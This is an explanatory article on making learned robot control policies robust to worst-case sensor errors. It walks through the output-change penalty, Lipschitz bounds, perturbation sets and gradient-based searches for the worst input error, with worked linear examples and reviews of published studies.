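# Training robot control policies to keep their actions steady under worst-case input errors

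## What is a learned control policy, and how can a small input error upset it?

A learned control policy is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands, and that engineers train on data instead of writing by hand. In current research, the function is nearly always a neural network, a chain of layers that each multiply their input by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights) and then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. Researchers have trained such networks to move robot arms, to walk and to steer cars. In many of these networks, a very small error in a sensor reading can cause a large error in the command. One remedy is to add a training penalty for the largest change in output that a small input error can cause.

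### The control loop

In *Adversarially Regularized Policy Learning Guided by Trajectory Optimization*, Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2021) trained policies to move a simulated robot arm to a given position. The state is the true angle and velocity of every joint, together with the goal. The network receives an observation, which is the state plus any sensor errors, and outputs an action, which is one torque (turning force) for each joint. In their simplest version, only three joints move, and the network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

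The sensors measure angles and velocities, the network computes torques, and the motors apply them. The arm accelerates at a rate that depends on the torques and on its mass, gravity and friction. A fraction of a second later, the sensors measure the new angles and velocities, and the network computes again. This is called a closed loop because each action affects the next input. A wrong torque moves the arm to the wrong position, and the network has to compute the next torque from there. An image classifier has no such loop, so mislabeling one photograph does not change the next.

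*CMR* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, gives a bound on how fast the effect of an input error can grow. If the reading is never off by more than $\delta$, the policy multiplies an input difference by at most $M$, and the robot's physics multiplies a difference in state or action by at most $L$ at each step, then for $L$ above 1 the gap between the disturbed robot and an undisturbed one after $t$ steps is at most of the order of $L^t M \delta$. With $L = 1.05$, the factor $L^t$ passes 130 after 100 steps. The derivation leaves out the accumulated state error that itself passes through the policy. Including it raises the bound, because the growth factor becomes $L(1+M)$. The actual gap can be smaller, since a good controller pulls the robot back towards its path and so shrinks errors. Training can change only $M$, because $\delta$ depends on the sensors and $L$ on the robot's body.

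### Two ways to train a policy

In imitation learning, a network is given examples of states paired with the right action for each, and training adjusts its weights until its outputs match. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, minimises the average squared difference between the network's torque and the example torque. The examples may come from a human operator or a computer. Zhao and colleagues compute theirs by trajectory optimisation, which uses the arm's equations of motion to find a movement with a low value of a chosen objective. With the full equations, this is too slow to run while the arm is moving, so they train a network to replace it.

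An imitation policy learns from examples of good movements. Its first small mistake takes the arm slightly off those movements, into states for which it has few examples or none, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger. Researchers call this compounding error.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The robot tries actions, a reward function scores every step (for a simulated walker, mostly by how fast it moves forward), and training looks for the weights that collect the most reward. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. The arm's state therefore has to include velocities, because an arm at rest and an arm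 in full swing can have identical joint angles but move very differently afterward.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The discounted return of an episode is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, use 0.99, a common choice. At that setting a reward 100 steps away carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

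Many policies for continuous commands such as torques are Gaussian, meaning they output a bell curve over possible commands, and the robot draws one at random at each step. The randomness lets it try nearby commands and learn which work better. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues use a typical design in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*. The network computes the middle of the curve from the state, and the width is a separate learned parameter that is the same in every state. An input error therefore shifts the middle of the curve but doesn't change its width.

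An actor-critic method trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from a state, or from a particular action in that state. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. Some versions instead adjust the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. After training, the robot needs only the actor, but an attacker can still use the critic to identify bad actions, as Pattanaik and colleagues did.

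### Why a network's output can jump

Both kinds of training shape the network's output at the states that the robot or the examples visit, but neither directly controls how steeply the output changes between those states. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Mordatch and Todorov that a neural policy's derivatives can be irregular even where the policy reproduces the example movement.

The standard measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over any pair of inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes it as the worst-case sensitivity of the output to small input changes. Each layer of a network has its own constant, and *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) explains, for both actors and critics, how multiplying these constants gives an upper bound for the whole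 network. For example, five layers that can each stretch a difference threefold could together stretch it 243-fold. Real networks usually stay well below this bound because their layers rarely all stretch the same direction.

Training tends to increase the Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a lower bound on it grew 63-fold from the start to the end of training in a network 256 units wide, and 40-fold in one 65,536 units wide. Both networks were trained on a small classification task, so these figures are weak evidence of how steep a torque policy gets.

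The number of inputs also affects how much a small error can change the output. If a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum near a given input, shifting each input value by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction changes the output by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has 17 terms for a simulated two-legged runner with 17 inputs, and 28,224 for a policy that plays a video game from four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels. Many tiny shifts can therefore add up to a large change in an image policy's output. A policy that reads joint sensors has far fewer terms, so its output must change steeply in particular directions before a small error does damage.

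### Wrong reading, real movement, changed physics

Mandlekar and colleagues write the robot and its sensors as two equations:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \mu) + \nu, \qquad o_t = g(s_t) + \omega.$$

The state $s$ changes according to the physics $f$, whose parameters $\mu$ include masses and friction. The disturbance $\nu$ physically moves the robot. The observation $o$ is a function of the state plus a sensing error $\omega$.

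Suppose the arm's elbow is at 40 degrees but the sensor reports 41. Because of this sensing error, the network computes a torque suited to 41 degrees, and the motor applies it to an elbow at 40. If somebody instead bumps the arm so that the elbow really is at 41 degrees, the sensor reports 41 and the network computes the same torque, which is now correct. Finally, suppose the elbow is at 40, the sensor reports 40, and the forearm is lighter than the one in training. The reading and the torque are the same as in training, but the arm moves differently.

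The network receives the same number from the bump and the faulty sensor, so it cannot distinguish them. Any training that brings the torque at a reading of 41 closer to the torque at 40 therefore also weakens the response to a real displacement of one degree. Whether this hurts performance depends on how sharply the task needs the robot to respond.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates sensing errors with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are slightly wrong, the car's true position is unchanged, but a policy that relies on them may drive it into a wall. The paper contrasts this with an older theory, the robust Markov decision process, in which the policy receives the true state but the environment may follow the worst of a set of physical laws. That theory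 suits changes in mass or length.

Other papers study real disturbances to the robot or its surroundings, rather than errors in its input. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network that pushes on the robot, such as on the foot of a one-legged hopper, and earns reward when the first network does badly. They also use these pushes as a substitute for physics errors, on the argument that extra friction acts like an extra force at the point of contact. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), learned pushes on the body of a simulated four-legged robot made it fall as it walked over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. After further training against those pushes, a new attack still found a weakness to sideways forces, which the first attack had not used. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning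 against Environmental State Perturbation*, instead change the robot's surroundings before the episode starts, for example by putting an onion on an empty counter in a cooking game.

Recent test suites test these cases separately. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has separate sources of disturbance for the observation, the environment and the action, where an action disturbance changes the command between the network and the motor. *RobustRLlib* (2026) also records where each disturbance enters the loop, and it includes delayed commands and sensor offsets that are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a claim that a policy is "robust" means little unless the reader knows which error its designers tested. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests on their arm: noise on the sensor reading, noise on the true state as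 it changed, and arm links each 0.25 kg lighter than in training.

### The demonstrations of 2017

Computer-vision researchers already knew that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) reported that such changes could also upset trained policies, and described their work as the first to show this. The policies played four Atari games from images and had been trained with three different algorithms. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. This is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered picture in that format would erase the attack. The result is therefore better evidence that the networks were very sensitive to small input changes than that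 such attacks are a practical danger.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with deliberately chosen errors on a policy that played Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the policy, but chosen errors defeated it at far lower levels. A policy can therefore pass a noise test even if its output changes sharply in places that random noise almost never reaches. The paper also plotted which move the policy picked for images surrounding a single frame, and found a patchwork in which a small change to the image changed the move. Retraining on disturbed frames made the policy harder to defeat, but the patchwork looked, if anything, more broken up. This suggests, from one frame of one game, that a policy can become more resistant to an attack without its output becoming smoother.

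The timing of errors also matters. Kos and Song found that altering only the frames in which the policy's estimate of its prospects was high, about 120 per episode, did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, about 125 per episode. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports a similar effect in five Atari games, where well-timed errors reduced the player's reward as much as errors at every step did, though there were only a quarter as many.

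The same year, Mandlekar and colleagues tested policies for simulated robots on four tasks, including balancing a pole and walking on two legs. The policies took joint angles and velocities as input, and the disturbances pushed them towards larger torques. Ordinary training produced a pole-balancing policy that failed easily when the disturbance changed the robot's true state. They left out their results on sensing errors for lack of space. In December, Pattanaik and colleagues corrupted the input reading itself on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, where the policy chose from a fixed list of moves. Scores fell sharply. A policy built from smooth bump-shaped functions held up better than the neural network. They attributed this to the network being "jerky", but did not measure its slopes. For their torque-controlled robots, they reported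 only tests with altered physics.

None of these five papers showed how a torque-controlled robot performs when its sensors are wrong but everything else matches training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in 2020.

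## What exactly does the penalty measure?

The output-change penalty measures how far a small input error can move a policy's output. At a state $x$, it is the largest squared change that any error $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ can cause:

$$r(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|\pi(x) - \pi(x+\delta)\|^2.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the action at the correct reading and $\pi(x+\delta)$ is the action at the wrong one. Training averages $r(x)$ over many states, multiplies the average by a weight $\lambda$, and adds the result to the ordinary loss. For an imitation policy with $n$ examples, where $u_i$ is the correct action in state $x_i$, the total is

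$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\pi(x_i) - u_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i).$$

Zhao and colleagues train their arm with this loss, up to a constant factor, and set $\lambda$ to 1. In reinforcement learning, a loss based on reward replaces the first term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gave the general form and named it SR²L. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) uses SR²L with a second neural network that proposes the worst error.

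The correct action $u_i$ appears only in the first term. The penalty compares the policy's output with the same policy's output at a nearby input, so training can compute it in states where the right action is unknown. Similar, earlier penalties for image classifiers share this property. Because the penalty doesn't use the correct action, it also does not measure whether the policy's actions are any good. A policy that always outputs the same torque has a penalty of zero, and only the ordinary loss pushes it towards useful movement.

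Adding the penalty therefore relies on the assumption that the right action at $x+\delta$ is close to the right action at $x$. Shen and colleagues justify this by noting that differential equations govern simulated robots, so the best policy should change smoothly with the state. Zhao and colleagues make the same argument but exclude physical contact, where forces can change abruptly.

### A linear policy, by hand

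Suppose a policy with two inputs and two outputs multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1. In matrix form, $\pi(x) = Kx$, where $K = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ is called the gain matrix. An input error $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ changes the output by $(3\delta_1, \delta_2)$ in every state. Let $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Suppose first that "size" means Euclidean length, so that $\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 \le 0.01$. The squared change in the output is $9\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$. The first input has the larger gain, so the worst error is $(0.1, 0)$. The change is then 0.30, and the penalty is 0.09.

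Suppose instead that each input can be wrong by up to 0.1 regardless of the other. The perturbation set is a box (a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and the worst error is at a corner, $(0.1, 0.1)$. The output changes by $(0.3, 0.1)$, which has length $\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.316$, and the penalty is 0.10.

The two sets give similar numbers but affect training differently. With the Euclidean ball, the penalty is $\epsilon^2$ times the square of the larger gain, so it pushes down only the gain of 3. With the box, the penalty is $\epsilon^2(k_1^2 + k_2^2)$ for gains $k_1$ and $k_2$, so it pushes down both gains, and pushes three times as hard on the 3 as on the 1.

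Near any one state, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear policy, with its local slopes in place of $K$. The penalty should therefore grow roughly with the square of the radius when the radius is small. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports data that fit this. Ahn and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of a simulated hopper's policy, already trained to be smooth, and recorded half the mean squared change in its output. Doubling the noise limit from 0.05 to 0.10 (in units of each input's typical spread) raised this figure from 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.16 × 10⁻⁴. At 0.30 it was 36.5 × 10⁻⁴, while exact square growth predicts 37.4 × 10⁻⁴. These figures are averages over random errors, so they could still miss a narrow region where the output jumps.

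### Size of the change and steepness

The penalty is closely related to the local Lipschitz constant, which Zhao and colleagues define at a state $x$ as

$$C_x = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\pi(x) - \pi(x+\delta)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

This is the Lipschitz constant with the comparison limited to errors within the radius. No error in the ball is longer than $\epsilon$, so no change can exceed $\epsilon C_x$, and therefore

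$$\sqrt{r(x)} \le \epsilon\, C_x.$$

For the linear policy in the Euclidean ball, the two sides are equal, since $C_x$ is 3 and the largest change is 0.30. For a network, they can differ widely. Suppose the output rises by 0.01 as the input moves 0.0001 away from $x$, and is flat beyond that. The local Lipschitz constant is 100, but with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the largest change is 0.01, which gives 0.1 when divided by $\epsilon$. The penalty can therefore be low even where the slope is steep, if the steep part is short enough.

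The penalty bounds how much the policy's output can change under any input error up to size $\epsilon$, provided the inner maximisation, the search for the worst $\delta$, finds the maximum. Zhao and colleagues call it a measure of the local Lipschitz constant, the steepness of the network's response, which it tends to reduce but does not bound. For a robot, the size of the change is arguably the better thing to bound, since a motor responds to the torque it receives, however steeply the network's output changed to produce it.

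Shen and colleagues trace the idea to Hampel's 1974 work on robust statistics. His "local shift sensitivity" describes the worst effect, per unit of distance, of moving a single data point slightly. A penalty on the network's slopes at the state itself (its Jacobian) is closely related, but it misses any steep stretch that begins a short distance away.

### Policies that output a bell curve

For a Gaussian policy, the penalty has to measure the distance between two distributions over actions. Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For two Gaussian distributions with means $\mu(x)$ and $\mu(x+\delta)$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every action, it reduces to

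$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu(x) - \mu(x+\delta)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is the squared distance from before, now between the centres of the two curves and divided by $2\sigma^2$. If each motor has its own $\sigma$, each motor's squared change is divided by twice its own variance.

The KL divergence generally depends on which distribution comes first. Shen and colleagues avoid this by using the Jeffreys divergence, which they define as half the KL divergence in one order plus half in the other. For Gaussians of equal width the order makes no difference, so the Jeffreys divergence is the same expression. (They print it without the factor of 2, which only rescales the weight.)

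Dividing by the variance changes the penalty's strength during training. Suppose an input error moves the centre of the curve by 0.1. The penalty is 0.02 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.1$. Policies often start with wide curves, to explore, and narrow them later. In this example, the same penalty weight would then penalize the same shift 25 times as much. If the penalty's gradient also reaches $\sigma$, training can lower the penalty by widening the curve without making the centre any steadier. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by writing their penalty as a function of only the network weights that compute the centre.

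For policies that output a single action, Shen and colleagues use the squared distance, as Zhao and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues use the plain distance, because their theory bounds the loss of return by a quantity roughly proportional to that distance. The choice affects how much weight each state gets in the penalty. If the output can move by 1 in one state and by 0.1 in another, the squared distance gives the first state 100 times as much weight as the second, and the plain distance gives it 10 times as much.

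Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, examined an older smoothing method that used the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between distributions. This distance never exceeds 1, so when an input error changes the action distribution drastically, it sits near its ceiling and barely responds to a small improvement. The gradient then vanishes where the policy most needs smoothing. They replaced the distance with a version of the KL divergence, which has no ceiling, and found that one order of its arguments smoothed better than the other. Their method compares the policy at randomly drawn nearby points, so these results inform the choice of distance but not the worst-case search.

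### Only the visited states count

Training can compute $r(x)$ only at the states available to it. Zhao and colleagues use the points on the computed trajectories. Shen and colleagues use the states that the current policy has just visited in one version, and states saved from earlier in training in another. The first version also multiplies each state's penalty by $\gamma^t$, as the return does with rewards, so states late in an episode count for less.

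These states cover very little of the space. Zhao and colleagues use 5,000 trajectories of 300 steps, or 1.5 million states, for the simplest version of their arm, with nine inputs and a radius of 0.005. Even if none of the balls overlapped, they would fill about one part in $10^{14}$ of a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The arm never needs to enter most of that cube, and a network that is smooth at many nearby points will often be smooth between them. But the penalty gives no bound outside the balls, and a disturbed robot is likely to leave the states it visited in training.

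Averaging weakens the guarantee even at the visited states. Zhang and colleagues' theorem takes the maximum over all states, but they replace it with a sum over sampled states because a sum is easier to optimise. If 999 states have a penalty of 0.0001 and one has a penalty of 1, the average is only about 0.0011, although the maximum is 1.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka argue that averaging is one reason why the older method smoothed too little, since it keeps smoothing states that are already smooth and neglects the worst ones. Their remedy is a tilted loss,

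$$T \ln \sum_i \exp(\ell_i / T),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the weighted penalty at state $i$ and $T$ is the average penalty in the batch. A state with three times the average penalty then pulls on the network $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as hard as a state at the average. Adding this change alone to the older method brought no significant improvement, but taking it out of their full method, which also changes the distance measure and the weighting, made the results clearly worse. The tilt still concerns only states in the batch.

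### Radius, weight and units

A one-input example shows how the radius and weight act together. Suppose the examples follow $u = k^* x$, the policy is $\pi(x) = kx$, and the mean of $x^2$ over the examples is $m$. The imitation loss is $m(k - k^*)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda\epsilon^2 k^2$. The total is smallest at

$$k = k^* \,\frac{m}{m + \lambda \epsilon^2}.$$

The policy therefore ends up with a lower gain than the examples. With $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, its gain is 1% lower at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 50% lower at $\epsilon = 1$.

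In this example the radius and the weight matter only through the product $\lambda\epsilon^2$, so halving the radius and quadrupling the weight changes nothing. In a network, the radius also sets how far from each state the comparison reaches.

The formula also shows where a small radius can have an effect. Zhao and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ between 0.005 and 0.01. With a weight of 1 and a radius of 0.01, a gain on an input with $m = 1$ falls by only 0.01%. If the examples barely vary in some direction, with a typical spread of 0.01, then $m$ is 0.0001 and the same penalty halves the gain. The examples give the least information about the right slope in such directions, so a network is most likely to have learned a steep slope there by accident. Zhao and colleagues found that performance fell significantly at radii above 0.025, which they attribute to underfitting (the policy no longer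 matched its examples well). This may happen at so small a radius because the arm needs accurate torques in some of these narrow directions.

Other papers tune both the radius and the weight for each task. Shen and colleagues searched radii from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ and weights from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{2}$. For one learning algorithm, Zhang and colleagues searched weights between 0.1 and 3 on two small tasks and between 30 and 1,000 on the others. A suitable weight depends on the scale of the rewards, the actions and the penalty formula, so a value from one paper is of little use in another.

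The radius $\epsilon$ needs a unit, because a robot's inputs usually mix joint angles in radians with velocities in radians per second, and a single $\epsilon$ treats an error of 0.01 in each as equally large. That error is a little over half a degree for an angle, and a third of one percent for a joint turning at 3 radians per second. A common remedy is to divide every input by its standard deviation over the training data. If the standard deviation is 0.3 radians for the angle and 3 radians per second for the velocity, a radius of 0.05 then allows errors of 0.015 radians and 0.15 radians per second.

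Zhang and colleagues apply their box to normalised inputs, with radii from 0.05 for a two-legged walker, through 0.075 for a hopper and a humanoid, to 1.5 for a small reaching arm. If they normalise by the standard deviation, a radius of 1.5 allows errors larger than the input's usual variation. Ahn and colleagues scale their test noise by standard deviations. But an input's spread reflects how much the robot moves, not how accurate its sensor is. The definition allows each input to have its own radius, which an engineer who knows the sensors could set.

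The shape of the set of allowed errors matters more as the number of inputs grows. A box suits separate sensors that can all be wrong at once, while a Euclidean ball limits their combined error. With $n$ inputs, a corner of the box lies $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ from its centre. For Zhang and colleagues' humanoid, which has 376 inputs, this is about 19 times the ball's radius, so results for a box and a ball at the same $\epsilon$ are not comparable.

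The set also covers inputs that no sensor measures. Three of the nine inputs to Zhao and colleagues' arm policy are the goal angles, so the penalty also limits how sharply the torque responds to a new goal. Their pick-and-place policy also has an input that records whether the gripper holds an object. If its two values are 0 and 1, a radius of 0.01 is far too small to change one into the other, so the policy can still command very different torques in the two cases.

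Some methods do not use a fixed shape. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) treats two states as neighbours if the robot could have reached both from the same previous state. This definition follows the robot's physics, but it leaves out sensor errors that produce readings of states the robot could not have reached.

### Random errors and worst-case errors

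Averaging the squared change over random errors would take much less computation than searching for the worst error, but it can give a smaller number. For the linear policy, if an error has length exactly 0.1 and a random direction, its squared length splits evenly between the two inputs on average, 0.005 each. The mean squared change is therefore $9 \times 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.05$, compared with 0.09 in the worst case.

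The gap between the effects of worst-case and random errors grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a policy has 100 inputs and one output, which is 3 times the first input. The worst error changes only that input, and the squared change in the output is again 0.09. A random error of the same length has, on average, a hundredth of its squared length in that input, so the mean squared change is 0.0009, a hundredth of the worst case.

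When each input error is drawn uniformly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ (a box), the result depends on how the policy uses its inputs. The table adds a policy that multiplies each of the 100 inputs by 0.3 and sums the results.

| Policy | Perturbation set | Worst squared change | Mean under random errors | Mean as share of worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 3 and 1, two outputs | Euclidean ball | 0.09 | 0.05 | 56% |
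| Gains 3 and 1, two outputs | Box | 0.10 | 0.033 | 33% |
| One of 100 inputs matters | Euclidean ball | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 1% |
| One of 100 inputs matters | Box | 0.09 | 0.03 | 33% |
| All 100 inputs matter equally | Euclidean ball | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 1% |
| All 100 inputs matter equally | Box | 9 | 0.03 | 0.3% |

The last row has the largest gap because the worst error moves all 100 inputs in the harmful direction at once, while random errors mostly cancel. The gap comes from the direction of the errors, not their size. Kobayashi and Yamanaka point out that when many inputs vary at random within a box, the largest single error is nearly always close to the limit. With 100 inputs, it averages 99% of the limit.

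Multiplying the weight on the random average by 100 could make it match the worst-case penalty. For a linear policy with a single output and a Euclidean ball, this works exactly, because the random average is the worst case divided by the number of inputs, whatever the gains are.

The equivalence fails when there are several outputs. The random average then adds up all the squared gains, so penalizing it reduces harmless small gains along with the largest. Zhao and colleagues' full arm has 21 inputs and 7 outputs. For a linear policy of that size, the random average would be between a twenty-first and a third of the worst case, depending on how evenly the gains are spread. No single change of weight corrects for this difference in every state.

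It also fails when the network is far from linear near a state. If the output jumps in one narrow region of the ball, random errors will rarely land there, and increasing the penalty's weight does not help when the sampled errors miss the jump. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in their robot arm. Policies trained with random Gaussian errors kept a sharp peak in one joint's torque near the start of the movement, where the torque has to change quickly. Training with worst-case errors removed the peak.

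The same caution applies to measuring steadiness after training. Ahn and colleagues test their policies with ten random noise draws at each visited state, which measures how the policy responds to ordinary sensor noise. A policy like Kos and Song's Pong player, which failed only when the errors were deliberately chosen, could score well on this test.

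## How is the worst-case input error found during training?

To compute the output-change penalty, training has to find the input error that changes the policy's output most. It has to do this for every state in every batch, because each weight update can change the worst error. For a linear policy, the worst error can be calculated directly from the gains. For a neural network, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) notes that computing the exact range of outputs is usually intractable. Researchers therefore approximate the maximum change. Most use a gradient-based search, which can underestimate it, and some calculate an upper bound, which can be well above it.

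### Climbing towards the worst error

The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which both Shen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use. For each state $x$ in the batch, the computer does the following:

1. It draws a small random error $\delta$.
2. It runs the network on $x$ and on $x+\delta$ and measures the squared change in the output.
3. It computes the gradient of that change with respect to $\delta$, which gives, for each input, how fast the change would grow if that input's error grew.
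4. It moves $\delta$ a short step along the gradient.
5. If $\delta$ is now outside the perturbation set, it projects it back to the nearest allowed error. In a Euclidean ball, that means shrinking $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$. In a box, it means cutting each entry back to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, $K$.
7. It holds the final $\delta$ fixed, adds the weighted penalty to the ordinary loss, and updates the network's weights once.

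The error has to start somewhere other than zero. The gradient in step 3 is

$$\nabla_\delta \|\pi(x+\delta) - \pi(x)\|^2 = 2\,J^\top\big(\pi(x+\delta) - \pi(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is the table of the network's slopes at $x+\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are identical, so the bracket is zero and the gradient is exactly zero, however steep the network is. Zero error is the point where the change is smallest. A search that started there would never move, and the penalty would be zero for every policy.

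The linear policy with gains 3 and 1 illustrates gradient ascent on the input error. An initial error of $(0.0707, 0.0707)$, which has length 0.1, changes the output by $(0.212, 0.071)$, which has length 0.224. The gradient of the squared length of the output change is $(18\delta_1, 2\delta_2) = (1.27, 0.14)$, nine times as large for the first input as for the second. A step large enough to make the initial error negligible by comparison, followed by projection back to length 0.1, gives an error of $(0.0994, 0.0110)$ and increases the length of the output change to 0.298. A second such step increases it to 0.29998, and the true maximum is 0.300.

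For a linear policy and a Euclidean ball, this is power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each round multiplies the error by $K^\top K$, here $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, and rescales it. The error's second entry starts equal to the first, then falls to 1/9 of it after one round and 1/81 after two. If the gains were 3 and 2.9, the two entries would separate much more slowly, but this would do little harm because every full-length error would change the output by at least 0.29, close to the maximum of 0.3.

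Shorter steps take longer to change the error's direction. The table compares full-length steps with steps of length $0.2\epsilon$. In both cases, the error is projected onto the ball's surface after each step.

| Steps taken | Output change, full-length steps | Output change, steps of $0.2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (diagonal start) | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.298 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.268 |
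| 10 | 0.300 | 0.296 |

Shen and colleagues take ten steps with a step size of $0.2\epsilon$. If each step has that length, the search can travel $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball. In the example, ten steps reach 99% of the largest output change. A single step of that length reaches 81%, so the squared penalty is only 65% of its true value.

In the update rules given by Shen and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, the step size multiplies the gradient itself, so the distance moved also depends on how steep the policy is. In a direction with gain $k$, one step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1 + 2\eta k^2$. Zhao and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005 for their simplest arm. With a gain of 3, the factor is 1.09, so the error's direction barely changes from its random start. With a gain of 100, the factor is 101, and one step turns the error almost exactly toward the steep direction.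 A short search of this kind works best where the policy is steep, which is also where the penalty matters most.

Zhao and colleagues chose between one and three steps, and used one for both the three-joint and the seven-joint arm. Their paper counts steps inconsistently. In the formula in the text, the random draw is step 1, so a search with $K=1$ would take no gradient step and the penalty would be for random errors. In the algorithm listing, the random draw is step 0 and one gradient step follows. Only the listing fits their method, because they contrast it with training on random errors.

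### Where the climb gets stuck

Gradient ascent stops at any input error that changes the policy's output more than all nearby errors do, even if a more distant error would change it much more. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which uses the same search against image classifiers, acknowledges that the search reaches only such local maxima.

When the allowed input errors form a box, the search can miss the worst case even for a linear policy. Suppose errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each between -0.1 and 0.1, change the first output by $3(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$ and the second by $\delta_1 - \delta_2$. The error $(0.1, 0.1)$ changes the output by 0.6, the maximum. The error $(0.1, -0.1)$ changes it by only 0.2, but a search that reaches it stays there because any small change to either entry within the box reduces the effect. If the search starts at a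 uniformly random point in the box and each step moves both entries by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's signs, about one search in ten ends with an output change of 0.2. In those cases, the squared penalty is a ninth of its true value.

Running the search from several random starts and keeping the largest result reduces the risk of missing the true maximum, but takes several times as much computation. The result of any search is still only a lower bound on that maximum.

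### Adding noise at every step

Zhang and colleagues start their search at the true state, where the gradient is zero, and add random noise at every step instead of only at the beginning. The method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, after equations that physicists use for a particle that a force pulls in one direction while heat jostles it at random. With $\xi$ a fresh draw from a standard bell curve and $\Pi$ the projection, each step is

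$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\delta r(\delta_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\right).$$

The first step is only noise, which moves the error off zero, and the gradient guides the search from the second step on. Noise in later steps can also move the search out of a shallow local maximum. The parameter $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, so a large $\beta$ means little noise.

Anyone who reproduces the method from the paper has to correct two details. Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before the gradient, which would make the search look for the smallest output change. They also call $\beta$ a temperature parameter and set it to $10^{-5}$. For the simulated hopper, with a radius of 0.075 and a step size of 0.0075, putting this value into the formula would give noise with a standard deviation of about 39, over 500 times the radius, so the search would be random guessing.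 If $10^{-5}$ is instead the temperature and $\beta$ is its inverse, the standard deviation is 0.0004, which is far more plausible.

When the same search is used as an attack, it keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient plus noise, so every input moves by exactly one step each time. If the training search does this too, its first step moves every input in a random direction, which is wrong for about half of them. With ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, an input that starts in the wrong direction can end no further than $0.8\epsilon$ in the right one. For a policy with many equally important inputs, the search would then find an output change about 10% smaller than the largest one.

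Zhang and colleagues use ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ for Gaussian policies and five steps of size $\epsilon/5$ for policies that output a single action. For the Gaussian policies, they raise the radius from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of training. The policies that output a single action train for a million steps without the penalty, then half a million with a growing radius, and another half million at the full radius.

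### Calculating an upper limit instead

Convex relaxation calculates limits that the network's output cannot cross for any error in the perturbation set, without looking for a particular bad error. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time.

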